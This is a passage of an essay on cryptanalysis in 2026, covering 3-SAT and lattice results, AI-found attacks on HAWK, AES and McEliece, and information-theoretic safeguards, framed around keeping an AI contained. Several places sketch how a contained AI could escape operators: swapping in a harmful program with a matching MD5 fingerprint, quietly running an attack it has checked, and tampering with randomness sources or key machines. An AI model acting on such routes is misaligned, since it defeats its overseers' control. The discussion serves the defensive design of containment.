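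The new algorithms save very little. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, give the running time as

2^(O(n/√log n)),

where O leaves out a constant factor. If that constant were 1, a problem with a million variables would have its exponent divided by about 4.5. Dividing the exponent by 100 would take a problem with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

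On the same assumption, the new method would beat 1.31ⁿ on any problem with more than about 100 variables, which would make it very useful, but the real constants are enormous. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, written the day after the announcement, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the rules). That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does no better than exhaustive search below 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

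People soon tried to lower these thresholds. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) looked for the problem size at which Anthropic's method starts to beat the best older ones. It also estimated that algorithms of the same type, whatever their constants, would be no faster than the older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable method would need a different idea.

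### What the refutation means for one-way functions

Whether P = NP is still an open question, and one-way functions may well exist. The new running time grows faster than any fixed power of n, so it doesn't rule them out asymptotically. ETH wouldn't have guaranteed that one-way functions exist even if it had been true, because it concerned only the hardest 3-SAT problems.

The refutation does rule out exponential hardness for some simple functions. Suppose a function with an n-bit input needs only 20n logic gates. An attacker can turn reversing it into a 3-SAT problem with one variable for each input bit and each gate, or 21n in all. The new algorithms solve that problem in 2^(o(n)) steps, so reversing the function can't take 2^(cn) steps for any fixed c > 0. In 2000, Oded Goldreich proposed a candidate one-way function of roughly this kind, in which each output bit depends on only a few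 input bits. It could still be one-way, but not exponentially hard to reverse.

The same translation into 3-SAT does not help against AES. Karagiannis counts 6,400 AND gates in one AES-128 encryption, so the 3-SAT problem would have at least 6,400 variables. Even if the constant factor in the running time were 1, solving it would take about 2¹⁸⁰⁰ steps, whereas trying every key takes 2¹²⁸.

Strassle and Subercaseaux extended the result to every problem that a machine could solve by guessing an answer and checking it. This includes finding a cipher's key, but the result doesn't provide a practical way to do so. The exponent in their bound depends on the total number of steps needed to guess and check a key, which is far larger than the number of bits in the key.

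A weaker form of ETH has survived, which says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. Refuting it would require dividing the old exponent by at least some fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of √log n. Brunner and colleagues proved that this weaker form is equivalent to a hypothesis Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, and that researchers can use it to prove lower bounds in much the same way as they used ETH.

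OpenAI's refutation has had one direct effect on cryptanalysis. According to CIRG, the review panel of cryptographers, researchers have used it to design attacks that ordinary computers can run against structured lattices. The saving is again slight, and the panel treats these attacks as separate from the quantum algorithm Anthropic published on 30 November.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

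Anthropic's quantum algorithm offers a much larger asymptotic saving. Apart from some smaller factors, its running time is

n^(poly(k) log n),

where poly(k) stands for an expression that grows like some fixed power of k.

Here n and k describe the structure of the lattice. ML-KEM works with lists of n = 256 numbers, and each list represents a polynomial. Multiplying the polynomial by x moves every number one place along and brings the last one to the front with its sign changed. With n = 4, for example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (−4, 1, 2, 3). Repeating this produces a square block of numbers from its first row, so the computer needs to handle only that row. The table that defines the lattice problem is made of such blocks, k across and k down.

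In the smallest version of ML-KEM, k is 2, so the table has 512 rows and 512 columns. Its structure lets the computer work with four lists of 256 numbers instead of 262,144 separate numbers. The larger versions have k = 3 and k = 4.

Attackers had previously gained little from this repetition. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore it and treat a structured lattice like any other. The new algorithm uses the repetition, and if k stays fixed while n grows, its running time becomes n^(c log n) for some constant c. This is called quasi-polynomial time, and it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

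Putting ML-KEM's n, which is 256, into the formula and ignoring poly(k) gives a misleadingly low estimate of the attack's running time. The base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8, so the estimate is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps. The Bitcoin network computes that many hashes in a fiftieth of a second.

But that calculation leaves out nearly all the operations the attack would need. CIRG optimised the attack with the help of AI models, then estimated how many quantum operations it would take to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the related signature standard. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be far too few. For the formula to give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, the factors left out of its exponent would have to make the exponent more than 15 times as large.

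By comparison, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that Shor's algorithm could factor a 2,048-bit number with about three billion Toffoli gates, or roughly 2³¹. Quantum computers would be able to break RSA and elliptic curves long before they were big enough to run Anthropic's attack. As Ryan notes, Anthropic's paper also acknowledges that the attack isn't practical at the sizes the standards use.

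### Why the standards raise k

A designer can strengthen a lattice scheme by using longer lists (raising n) or more lists (raising k). ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k, so every security level can use the same fast multiplication routine. This also gives the larger versions less symmetry than a single long list would have.

The new attack scales badly as k increases with n fixed. When n is 256, its cost is 2^(64 × poly(k)), which is exponential in a power of k. The quasi-polynomial saving appears only when n grows.

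FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has selected for standardisation, increases n instead, from 512 in its smaller version to 1,024 in its larger one. If k stays the same, the bits of security against the new attack grow in proportion to (log₂ n)², which rises only from 81 to 100. Designers had expected doubling n to roughly double the bits. The older attacks still need far less computation at both sizes, so this shortfall doesn't matter yet, but increasing n would be a poor way to protect against an improved version of the new attack.

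The role of k also changed how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result. Before Anthropic released the paper, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the problems behind these standards could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the attack was no imminent danger. After the release, he added that the computation required is exponential in a power of k, and that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

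### Unstructured lattices and NIST's response

The three papers that Anthropic released alongside the attack strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also told the reviewers that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, whether structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices can resist quantum computers. The panel asked AI labs to publish which systems they try to break, which ones they fail to break, and how much effort they spend on each.

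Aaronson recalls asking people in 2022 why they didn't just accept larger keys in return for a less structured problem, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. The middle version of ML-KEM has a public key of 1,184 bytes, while FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, needs 15,632 bytes at the same security level. The extra 14 kilobytes are a real burden for a web browser that opens thousands of connections a day, but they would hardly matter for a containment scheme that exchanges a few keys a day.

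Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic said the findings made it somewhat less confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run, though it still ranked them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". NIST had already chosen HQC, a scheme based on error-correcting codes, as a backup to ML-KEM.

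On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to these standards, starting with the riskiest systems. It also mentioned the NSA's separate warning about ciphers in use.

Even a weakened lattice scheme would resist a quantum attacker better than the systems it replaces, which have no defence against Shor's algorithm. This is a reason to speed up the move to lattice schemes even though they have just lost some of their theoretical support. CIRG gave much the same reason for continuing the transition, and added that users should combine schemes based on different mathematics and be ready to replace any of them.

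### Harmless or an early warning?

Neither result comes close to working at a real key size. Ryan advises people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, since they are more likely to expose their data through a mistake in a hurried change. Aaronson agrees that there is no immediate danger but warns that constants "can be and very often are improved!"

A theoretically faster algorithm may or may not become practical. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.81 steps instead of n³, and programmers do use it. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the exponent to 2.376 in 1990, and later researchers have lowered it slightly further. But after more than 35 years of work, nobody uses the 1990 method or its successors, because the exponents leave out constant factors that are too large in practice.

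In factoring, a theoretical improvement did become practical. The number field sieve grew out of an idea that John Pollard proposed in 1988 for numbers of a special form. It takes less computation than the quadratic sieve for numbers above about 124 digits, according to the usual formulas. The team that factored the 129-digit RSA challenge in 1994 still used the quadratic sieve. Two years later, another team factored a 130-digit number with the number field sieve, and every record for general numbers since then has used it.

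The difference came from how much work the two sieves take at the point where they are equally fast. According to the formulas, this is about 2⁵⁸ steps, which was nearly feasible in the 1990s, so even modest improvements were worth having. When the crossing point is far beyond any possible computation, the old method remains faster for every problem anyone can solve, and better programming won't change that.

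By this test, the 3-SAT algorithms do not threaten ciphers. To threaten them, the algorithms would have to gain on problems with thousands of variables, but the present approach can at best produce a gain at 2⁶⁰⁰⁰. Somebody might invent a completely different algorithm, but that was equally possible before October.

The lattice attack has much more room to improve. To bring the work it needs against the smallest version of ML-KEM down to 2¹²⁸, researchers would have to reduce the factor multiplying the exponent from more than 15 to about 2. That may be impossible, and the attack would still need an enormous quantum computer. But factors like this often fall once many people work on an algorithm, and CIRG thinks it's reasonable to expect improvements in the near future. It doesn't know whether they will reduce the work needed to break real systems.

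Oded Regev linked lattices to a quantum puzzle called the dihedral coset problem in 2002. Also in November 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* presented a fast method for solving one version of it. The method needs a modulus made up of small prime factors, so it doesn't apply directly to ML-KEM, whose modulus is the single prime 3,329. Still, it is another case in which a problem close to lattice cryptography turned out to be easier than it looked.

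A superintelligent attacker would also try to improve the published attack. The estimate of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations is a good guide to what people can do with the attack today, but we can infer very little from it about the best attack that exists. A defender who needs public-key encryption to last for decades should therefore treat the lattice result as a warning and accept the larger keys. AES isn't built on lattices, so the result isn't a comparable reason to distrust it.

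## Attacks that made real ciphers weaker

Some attacks have weakened real schemes at the key sizes their designers chose, unlike the 3-SAT and lattice results. People found the most famous of these without help from AI. In July 2026, an AI model weakened a signature scheme that was a serious candidate to become a standard. In December, US and British officials said new discoveries affect algorithms already in use.

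### MD5, SHA-1 and SIKE

Ronald Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. It gives each input a 128-bit fingerprint, so an attacker who hashes about 2⁶⁴ random inputs can expect two of them to have the same fingerprint. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues published pairs of messages with matching fingerprints. Finding such a pair took them only about an hour on a large IBM server. They used messages that differed in a few bits, chosen so that the differences cancelled out by the end of the calculation.

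Many organisations went on using the hash function MD5 after researchers had found collisions in it. In 2012, investigators discovered that a spy program called Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. The cryptographer Marc Stevens worked out that its makers had used a collision method nobody had published.

The NSA designed SHA-1, which became a US standard in 1995. Its fingerprints are 160 bits long, so finding a collision should take about 2⁸⁰ steps. In 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to find one in about 2⁶⁹. Researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced the first actual collision in 2017, after about 2⁶³ steps. Users therefore had twelve years to replace SHA-1 between the 2005 result and the first collision.

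Nobody has published a feasible way to reverse either function. An attacker can create two inputs that share an MD5 fingerprint, but can't feasibly match the fingerprint of an input somebody else wrote. Suppose an AI writes a program and its operators approve it by recording its MD5 fingerprint. The AI could have prepared a harmless version for them to inspect and a harmful one with the same fingerprint to swap in later. It couldn't do this with a program the operators had written themselves.

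Users of SIKE, the public-key scheme that failed in 2022, had far less warning. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying method in 2011. In July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum standards. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had a program that recovered keys for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core, and for the largest in less than a day.

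Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in 2022 using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers studied. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that the extra points SIKE's users publish were a weakness in some related schemes, but his attack didn't work on SIKE itself.

Failures like this are common among new schemes. *The McEliece cryptosystem* (Bernstein, 2025) reports that by March 2025 researchers had broken 48% of the 69 schemes in the first round of NIST's competition.

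### HAWK and an overlooked symmetry

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme published in 2022. Its signatures are just 555 bytes long, and computing them requires only whole-number arithmetic. In May 2026 it became the only lattice scheme to reach the third round of NIST's competition for additional signature standards. NIST also encouraged closer study of the problem on which HAWK's security depends.

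In HAWK, the secret key is a set of vectors in a grid of whole-number points. The public key gives only the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them. Suppose the secret vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Their squared lengths are 5 and 2, and their dot product is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. An attacker who sees only the numbers 5, 2 and 3 has to find two whole-number vectors that produce them. This is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, uses 1,024 dimensions.

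HAWK stores its numbers in lists that represent polynomials, as ML-KEM does. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem used a symmetry that reverses the order of the numbers after the first and changes their signs, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (1, −4, −3, −2). Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview used a simpler symmetry, which changes the sign of every second number and turns the same list into (1, −2, 3, −4).

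Applying this change to the secret key produces a second key, and some matrix V converts the first key into the second. The attacker knows neither key, but can use the public key to write down linear equations that V must satisfy. The solutions form a lattice with only 512 dimensions, and V is one of its shortest vectors. Published algorithms can then find V and turn it into a key that signs messages.

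van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already proved that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of HAWK's lattice could halve its bits of security. They didn't have such a symmetry, and Claude found one.

Straznickas and Weis estimate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the attack reduces the work of recovering a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ elementary operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and a HAWK-1024 key from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸². NIST estimates that searching for an AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁴³ such operations and an AES-256 key about 2²⁷², so the attack leaves both versions of HAWK well below their intended security levels. A less cautious estimate, based on the HAWK designers' methods, puts HAWK-512 at about 2⁸¹. All these figures leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which would be considerable.

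The designers had also offered a deliberately small version, HAWK-256, as a challenge. Anthropic's announcement said the expected work of breaking it had fallen from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The paper gives 2⁶² and 2³⁸, and counts only one run of the step that takes the most computation. Straznickas and Weis confirmed that the attack works by recovering working keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, in a few hours each on a single 96-core server.

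Claude found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Its supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, then another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Claude had previously found coding errors in cryptographic libraries, but this flaw was in the design, so no software patch could have fixed it.

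Human cryptographers were also working on HAWK, and in June 2026 four of them proposed a much faster attack that depended on some unproven but plausible assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days testing it with the help of AI models. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8, but in none of the 51 trials at size 16. Between those sizes, a quantity that determines how many attempts the attack needs rose from 242 to about 87,000, which meant that one of the assumptions was wrong and the attack would be hopeless at real sizes.

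Cong Ling, one of the four, wrote on NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Another researcher reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with little guidance, had produced a separate attack on HAWK that was weaker than Claude's. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Before July 2026, researchers' benchmark attack on seven rounds dated from 2013.

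In that method, the attacker first builds an enormous table of the ways the middle four rounds can behave. The attacker then guesses nine bytes of key material that affect the outer rounds, works inwards from real encrypted messages, and checks whether the result is in the table.

Nasr and Carlini explain in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* how Claude removed the need to guess one of nine bytes. Claude used the algebraic formula behind the AES substitution step to label the table entries in a way that doesn't depend on the ninth byte, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. At first, computing the labels took as much work as it saved, so Claude also found shortcuts that cut the work of computing them by a factor of over a thousand.

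The attacker's calculation now takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, depending on how one counts, down from 2^99. That is 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker still has to persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages with the same key. A victim who could encrypt as fast as the Bitcoin network computes hashes would need about 1,200 years to encrypt them all.

Speeding up the rest of the attack hardly helps, because collecting the messages was already most of the work. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a version that balances the work between the two parts takes 2^96.3 steps, about six and a half times fewer than the 2013 attack. None of this affects the full ten-round cipher, where the best known attack still needs about a quarter as many steps as trying every key.

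Claude did not readily attempt the attack. Its first replies said that AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind and that there was nothing easy to find. Its operators sent a few short messages urging it to continue, and it generated a billion tokens over about a week. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the resulting attack before they were convinced it was correct. Nobody can run the attack at full size, so they proved part of it in Lean and ran the whole method on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key.

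The day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which improves the same 2013 attack by exploiting the same part of the substitution step. They almost certainly began the work before the announcement, so people would probably have found something similar without Claude.

Claude made faster progress on less famous ciphers. LEA, an international standard for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while Claude's needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* also describes an attack on the full version of SpoC, an encryption design that never became a standard. Two Claude models independently found a way to recover its 128-bit key with two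 queries.

### McEliece

Robert McEliece proposed his encryption scheme in 1978. The public key is a large table of bits that describes an error-correcting code, a way of encoding messages so that the recipient can correct errors. The sender encodes a message and deliberately flips some of the bits. The private key reveals a hidden pattern in the code that makes the flipped bits easy to find. Without the key, the table looks random, and finding errors in a random code takes an enormous amount of work.

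*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) describes a much faster way to tell a McEliece public key from a random table. The test leaves out one column and finds equations that all the other columns satisfy. The missing column also satisfies them in a real key, but often doesn't in a random table. Repeating the test with other columns makes the answer nearly certain.

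The consultant Marin Ivezic reports the paper's estimates in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026). The first two columns of figures below are for recognising a key, and the last is for the best practical method of decrypting a message.

| Version of Classic McEliece | Recognising a key, before | Recognising a key, now | Decrypting a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2²⁹⁸ | 2¹¹⁴ | 2¹⁵¹ |
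| Largest | 2⁶⁹¹ | 2¹²⁴ | 2²⁸⁷ |

The new test would also need between 13 and 380 exabytes of storage, although its inventors didn't try to reduce this.

AI Frontiers presented this result as an AI-assisted attack that took McEliece below NIST's thresholds, which overstates it in two ways. Recognising a public key doesn't let anyone read a message, and Classic McEliece (2024), written by the scheme's designers, had pointed out that the scheme's security doesn't depend on keys looking random. People also found the main idea without AI, while trying to build something else. They then used AI to check the results, draft some of the proofs and make the attack more efficient.

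The same paper suggests a way to decrypt messages, but part of it is unproven. The method has to identify which bits the sender flipped, and it identified all of them in 1,769 of 1,800 small-scale trials. Ghoshal and colleagues couldn't test the complete attack because even the smallest suitable test would require solving equations in about 130 million unknowns. Saarinen calls the attack a conjecture and has found no convincing evidence either way.

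This was the second scare in a few months. In June, Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues (2026) had published a different attack on McEliece-type schemes. The designers, the Classic McEliece Team, replied with *Notes on recent speculation* (2026), about a claim that an attack on the smallest version "uses only" 2⁶¹⁰ operations.

Work with AI has led to actual key recoveries against weaker relatives of Classic McEliece. When a research institute in Abu Dhabi closed its public McEliece challenge in May 2024, the highest-rated key anyone had broken was rated 83. Saarinen's experiments with AI led to a method, described in *HOVER* (2026), that broke five more keys, with ratings as high as 252. Three of them took between three and seven minutes on a laptop. However, the ratings measure resistance to a very crude search, and the method works only on keys with special parameters that Classic McEliece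 avoids.

### The government warnings

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography people now rely on. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also published guidance telling operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several cryptographic methods that the government had never approved for those networks. Some of these methods are common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. The NSA didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened the methods.

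Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke to journalists the next day. Martin reports that Whitehouse said the discovery concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's lattice research. He refused to name them or to say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. His agency had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, and he referred questions about who made it to the NSA.

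Eight technology companies joined the call to upgrade, according to *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026). *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears* (Chan, 2026) reports that they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Apple. On 6 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their own unreleased models had found the weaknesses. The two companies won't publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

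Outsiders still don't know which algorithms are affected or how much work an attack would take. Schneier suspects the discovery concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, where finding a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps. If the discovery cut that to 2¹¹⁰, mathematicians would be astonished, but the Bitcoin network would still need some 40,000 years to perform that many steps. At 2⁸⁰ steps, the network would need 19 minutes.

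The official statements contain a few hints about the attack. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to exploit the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". That suggests an attack that needs resources a government might have. The NSA's guidance also allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Larger keys wouldn't help much against an attack as efficient as Shor's, so the agency may think the new attack becomes much harder as keys grow. But officials who want to keep a method secret will choose their words carefully, and these inferences are only guesses.

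There is a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing the attack before people have replaced the affected systems would let anyone use it. But outsiders cannot check the claim or work out which other schemes might share the weakness. If the two companies are right, AI has already found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, which supports the standing objection more strongly than what happened to HAWK.

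### Which schemes fell

The most badly weakened schemes were efficient ones. Rivest designed MD5 to run fast on the computers of 1991. SIKE had unusually small public keys, and HAWK had short signatures and simple arithmetic. SIKE and HAWK were efficient because of their algebraic structure, which attackers could exploit. Classic McEliece, by contrast, has public keys of at least 261 kilobytes, and nobody has come close to breaking it.

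Age is a less reliable guide to security. HAWK was less than four years old when an attack weakened it, but MD5, SHA-1 and SIKE had each lasted at least ten years. MD5 and SHA-1 are also the kind of messy symmetric design that Schneier and Green trust most, so such designs can fail too. AES has held up better, after far more study, and its three extra rounds kept Claude's improved attack from threatening the full cipher.

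The next table shows how much extra hardware an attacker would have needed to match the gain from each new idea. The SIKE figure is a rough lower limit, and the AES figure is for the balanced attack.

| Scheme | Years since publication | Who found the attack | Equivalent increase in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 13 | People | About 30 million times |
| SHA-1 (2005 attack) | 10 | People | 2,000 times |
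| SIKE, smallest version | 11 | People | More than a billion billion times |
| HAWK-512 | Less than 4 | Claude | 4 trillion times |
| AES-128, seven rounds | 28 | Claude | 6.5 times |

Nearly all of these gains came from ideas. The attackers didn't need unusual computers, though Claude needed a fair amount of computing to find its ideas. An AI that secretly controlled a data centre would therefore gain much more by using it for mathematical research than for trying keys.

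Research can weaken a scheme only if the scheme has a flaw. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on each of its two main projects and used the same model for both. The HAWK project improved the attack by a factor of four trillion, and the AES project by a factor of less than seven. A more capable model would presumably have improved both attacks further, but the difference between the results came from the ciphers. That difference is the best evidence so far that choosing a cipher carefully still matters a great deal against an AI attacker.

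### Checking the results

Saarinen thinks models have improved so quickly partly because developers can train them on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Results in cryptanalysis can also be checked, according to AI Frontiers. HAWK is a clear example, because the official software either accepts or rejects signatures made with a recovered key.

Nobody can run the seven-round AES attack, so it can't be tested that way. Green writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering that checking subtle results like this one is the main bottleneck. In his experience, models are better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

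Some published attacks are mistaken. In August 2026, Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which Regev had linked to lattices. Saarinen tried to formalise the argument with AI and found at least two steps that looked wrong. Three other researchers then showed that the algorithm doesn't solve the problem.

The bottleneck slows down defenders more than attackers. An AI trying to break out of a containment scheme needs an attack it can run, and one that takes 2⁸⁹ steps is too slow. It can check a practical attack by trying it on a key it has generated itself. The operators might never hear about the same attack, and if they did, they might need a month to understand it.

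## Protection that does not depend on computing limits

Some safeguards never give an attacker the information needed to break them, unlike HAWK, whose public key contained everything needed to work out the private key and was protected only by the amount of work required. The security of these safeguards is information-theoretic, meaning that it holds against an attacker with unlimited computation, and it would hold even if someone proved that P = NP. Premise 2 of the standing objection, that a safeguard is secure only against attackers with limited means, is therefore false for them. However, they need large amounts of secret key, which somebody has to deliver safely.

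### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is Caesar's cipher with a new random shift for every letter. Suppose an operator wants to send HALT and shares the random key XKQD with the recipient. Counting A as 0 and Z as 25, the operator adds each key letter to the message letter in the same position, wrapping from Z back to A. H (7) plus X (23) makes 30, which wraps to 4, or E. The full ciphertext is EKBW, and the recipient subtracts the key to recover HALT.

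An attacker who intercepts EKBW can try all 456,976 four-letter keys in a fraction of a second. Here are four of the results:

| Key tried | EKBW decrypts to |
|---|---|
| XKQD | HALT |
| IKTD | WAIT |
| SWGS | MOVE |
| FLCX | ZZZZ |

The complete search produces every four-letter string exactly once. The attacker could have written out that list without intercepting anything.

Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), called this property perfect secrecy. A cipher has it if, for every message m and ciphertext c,

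Pr[m, given c] = Pr[m].

Suppose an operator encrypts a four-letter message with a one-time pad, using a random four-letter key, and an attacker intercepts the ciphertext EKBW. For any four-letter message, exactly one key produces EKBW, so the chance of that ciphertext is 1 in 456,976 whatever the operator wrote. An attacker who already thought the message was 90% likely to be HALT therefore still thinks so after seeing EKBW. No calculation on the ciphertext can distinguish the possible messages, even on a quantum computer.

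The one-time pad doesn't hide the length of a message or the time it was sent. Shannon suggested encrypting and sending a blank when there is nothing to say, so that an eavesdropper can't tell whether there was a real message.

### Why the key must be as long as the message

Caesar's cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. To see how quickly an eavesdropper could work out a message encrypted this way, Shannon opened a book at random, took the letters "creases to" and calculated what the encrypted version would reveal. One letter revealed nothing. After four letters only two readings were left, the correct CREA at 37% and the incorrect PERN at 63%, and the fifth letter ruled out PERN.

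The longer a cipher's key, the longer a message can be before it has only one sensible reading. By Shannon's estimate of how predictable English is, an English message encrypted with AES-128 reaches that point at about 55 letters. An attacker with unlimited computation could decrypt a message of that length with every possible key and keep the result that made sense.

Shannon proved that no cipher with a short key can avoid this. Suppose an attacker decrypts a ciphertext with every possible key and lists the results. The list can't contain more messages than there are keys. If there are more possible messages than keys, at least one message is missing from the list, and the attacker can rule it out. The attacker has then learned something, so the secrecy isn't perfect. Perfect secrecy therefore requires

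number of keys ≥ number of possible messages.

A key must be at least n bits long to hide an arbitrary n-bit message. *Perfect Secrecy and Statistical Authentication* (Wichs and Dippel, 2017) describes the proof as essentially a formal version of exhaustive search. The proof's only assumption about the cipher is that the recipient can decrypt the message.

If the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", a single bit of key is enough for perfect secrecy. Shannon thought perfectly secret systems were suitable when there were few possible messages, or for correspondence between the highest levels of command. The Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, used one-time keys on paper tape, which each country delivered through its embassy.

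Each part of a one-time pad is secure for only one use. If an operator encrypts two messages with the same key, an attacker can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages. Correctly guessing part of one message then reveals the corresponding part of the other. In 1942 Soviet printers duplicated thousands of pad pages, which eventually let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

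The key also has to be truly random. If a computer stretches a 128-bit seed into a terabyte-long pad, there are only 2¹²⁸ possible pads, and an attacker with unlimited computation can try them all. Operators therefore need a physical source of randomness, such as electrical noise, and an AI that could tamper with that source might know the pad in advance.

### Splitting a secret

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret among several people so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. Suppose three custodians hold shares of the secret 5, and any two should be able to recover it. All arithmetic keeps only remainders on division by 13. Someone they trust picks a random slope, say 9, and works out the height of the line 5 + 9x at three places:

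- at x = 1, the height is 14, which leaves 1
- at x = 2, the height is 23, which leaves 10
- at x = 3, the height is 32, which leaves 6.

Each custodian gets one of these heights, and the secret is the height at x = 0. If the custodians with heights 1 and 10 meet, they find that the line rises by 9 at each step. Subtracting 9 from 1 gives the height at x = 0, which is −8, or 5 when only remainders count.

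The custodian with the share 10 can't learn anything about the secret alone. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 5, or 1 with a slope of 11, and each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since all the slopes were equally likely, all the secrets are still equally likely. This depends on using remainders, because in ordinary arithmetic the share would be 23. That would reveal that the secret was odd, since subtracting twice a whole number from 23 always leaves an odd number.

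Shamir replaces the line with a random curve of degree k − 1 so that recovering the secret requires k people. Any k points determine such a curve, while k − 1 points leave every secret equally possible. He compared this with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. With Shamir's scheme, each scientist carries one number no longer than the secret.

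If any three of five custodians can recover a key by combining their shares, the key survives the loss of two shares and stays secret even if a thief has copied two of the remaining three. The custodians can also replace their shares periodically by switching to a new random curve with the same secret. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so if they do this every year, a thief who steals one share a year never collects enough to recover the key.

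Custodians can still cheat. Suppose a custodian whose share is 1 reports 2 instead, so the pair calculates a secret of 7. The cheater knows that adding 1 to the share added 2 to the result, and can subtract 2 to get the true secret, 5, while the other custodian is left with the false one. Authenticating each share prevents this.

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Any three executives insert their cards into a machine, which assembles the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir noted that the machine holds no secrets between uses, so nobody has to protect it from inspection. It does need protection from tampering, because an AI that controlled the machine could copy the key the first time the machine assembled it.

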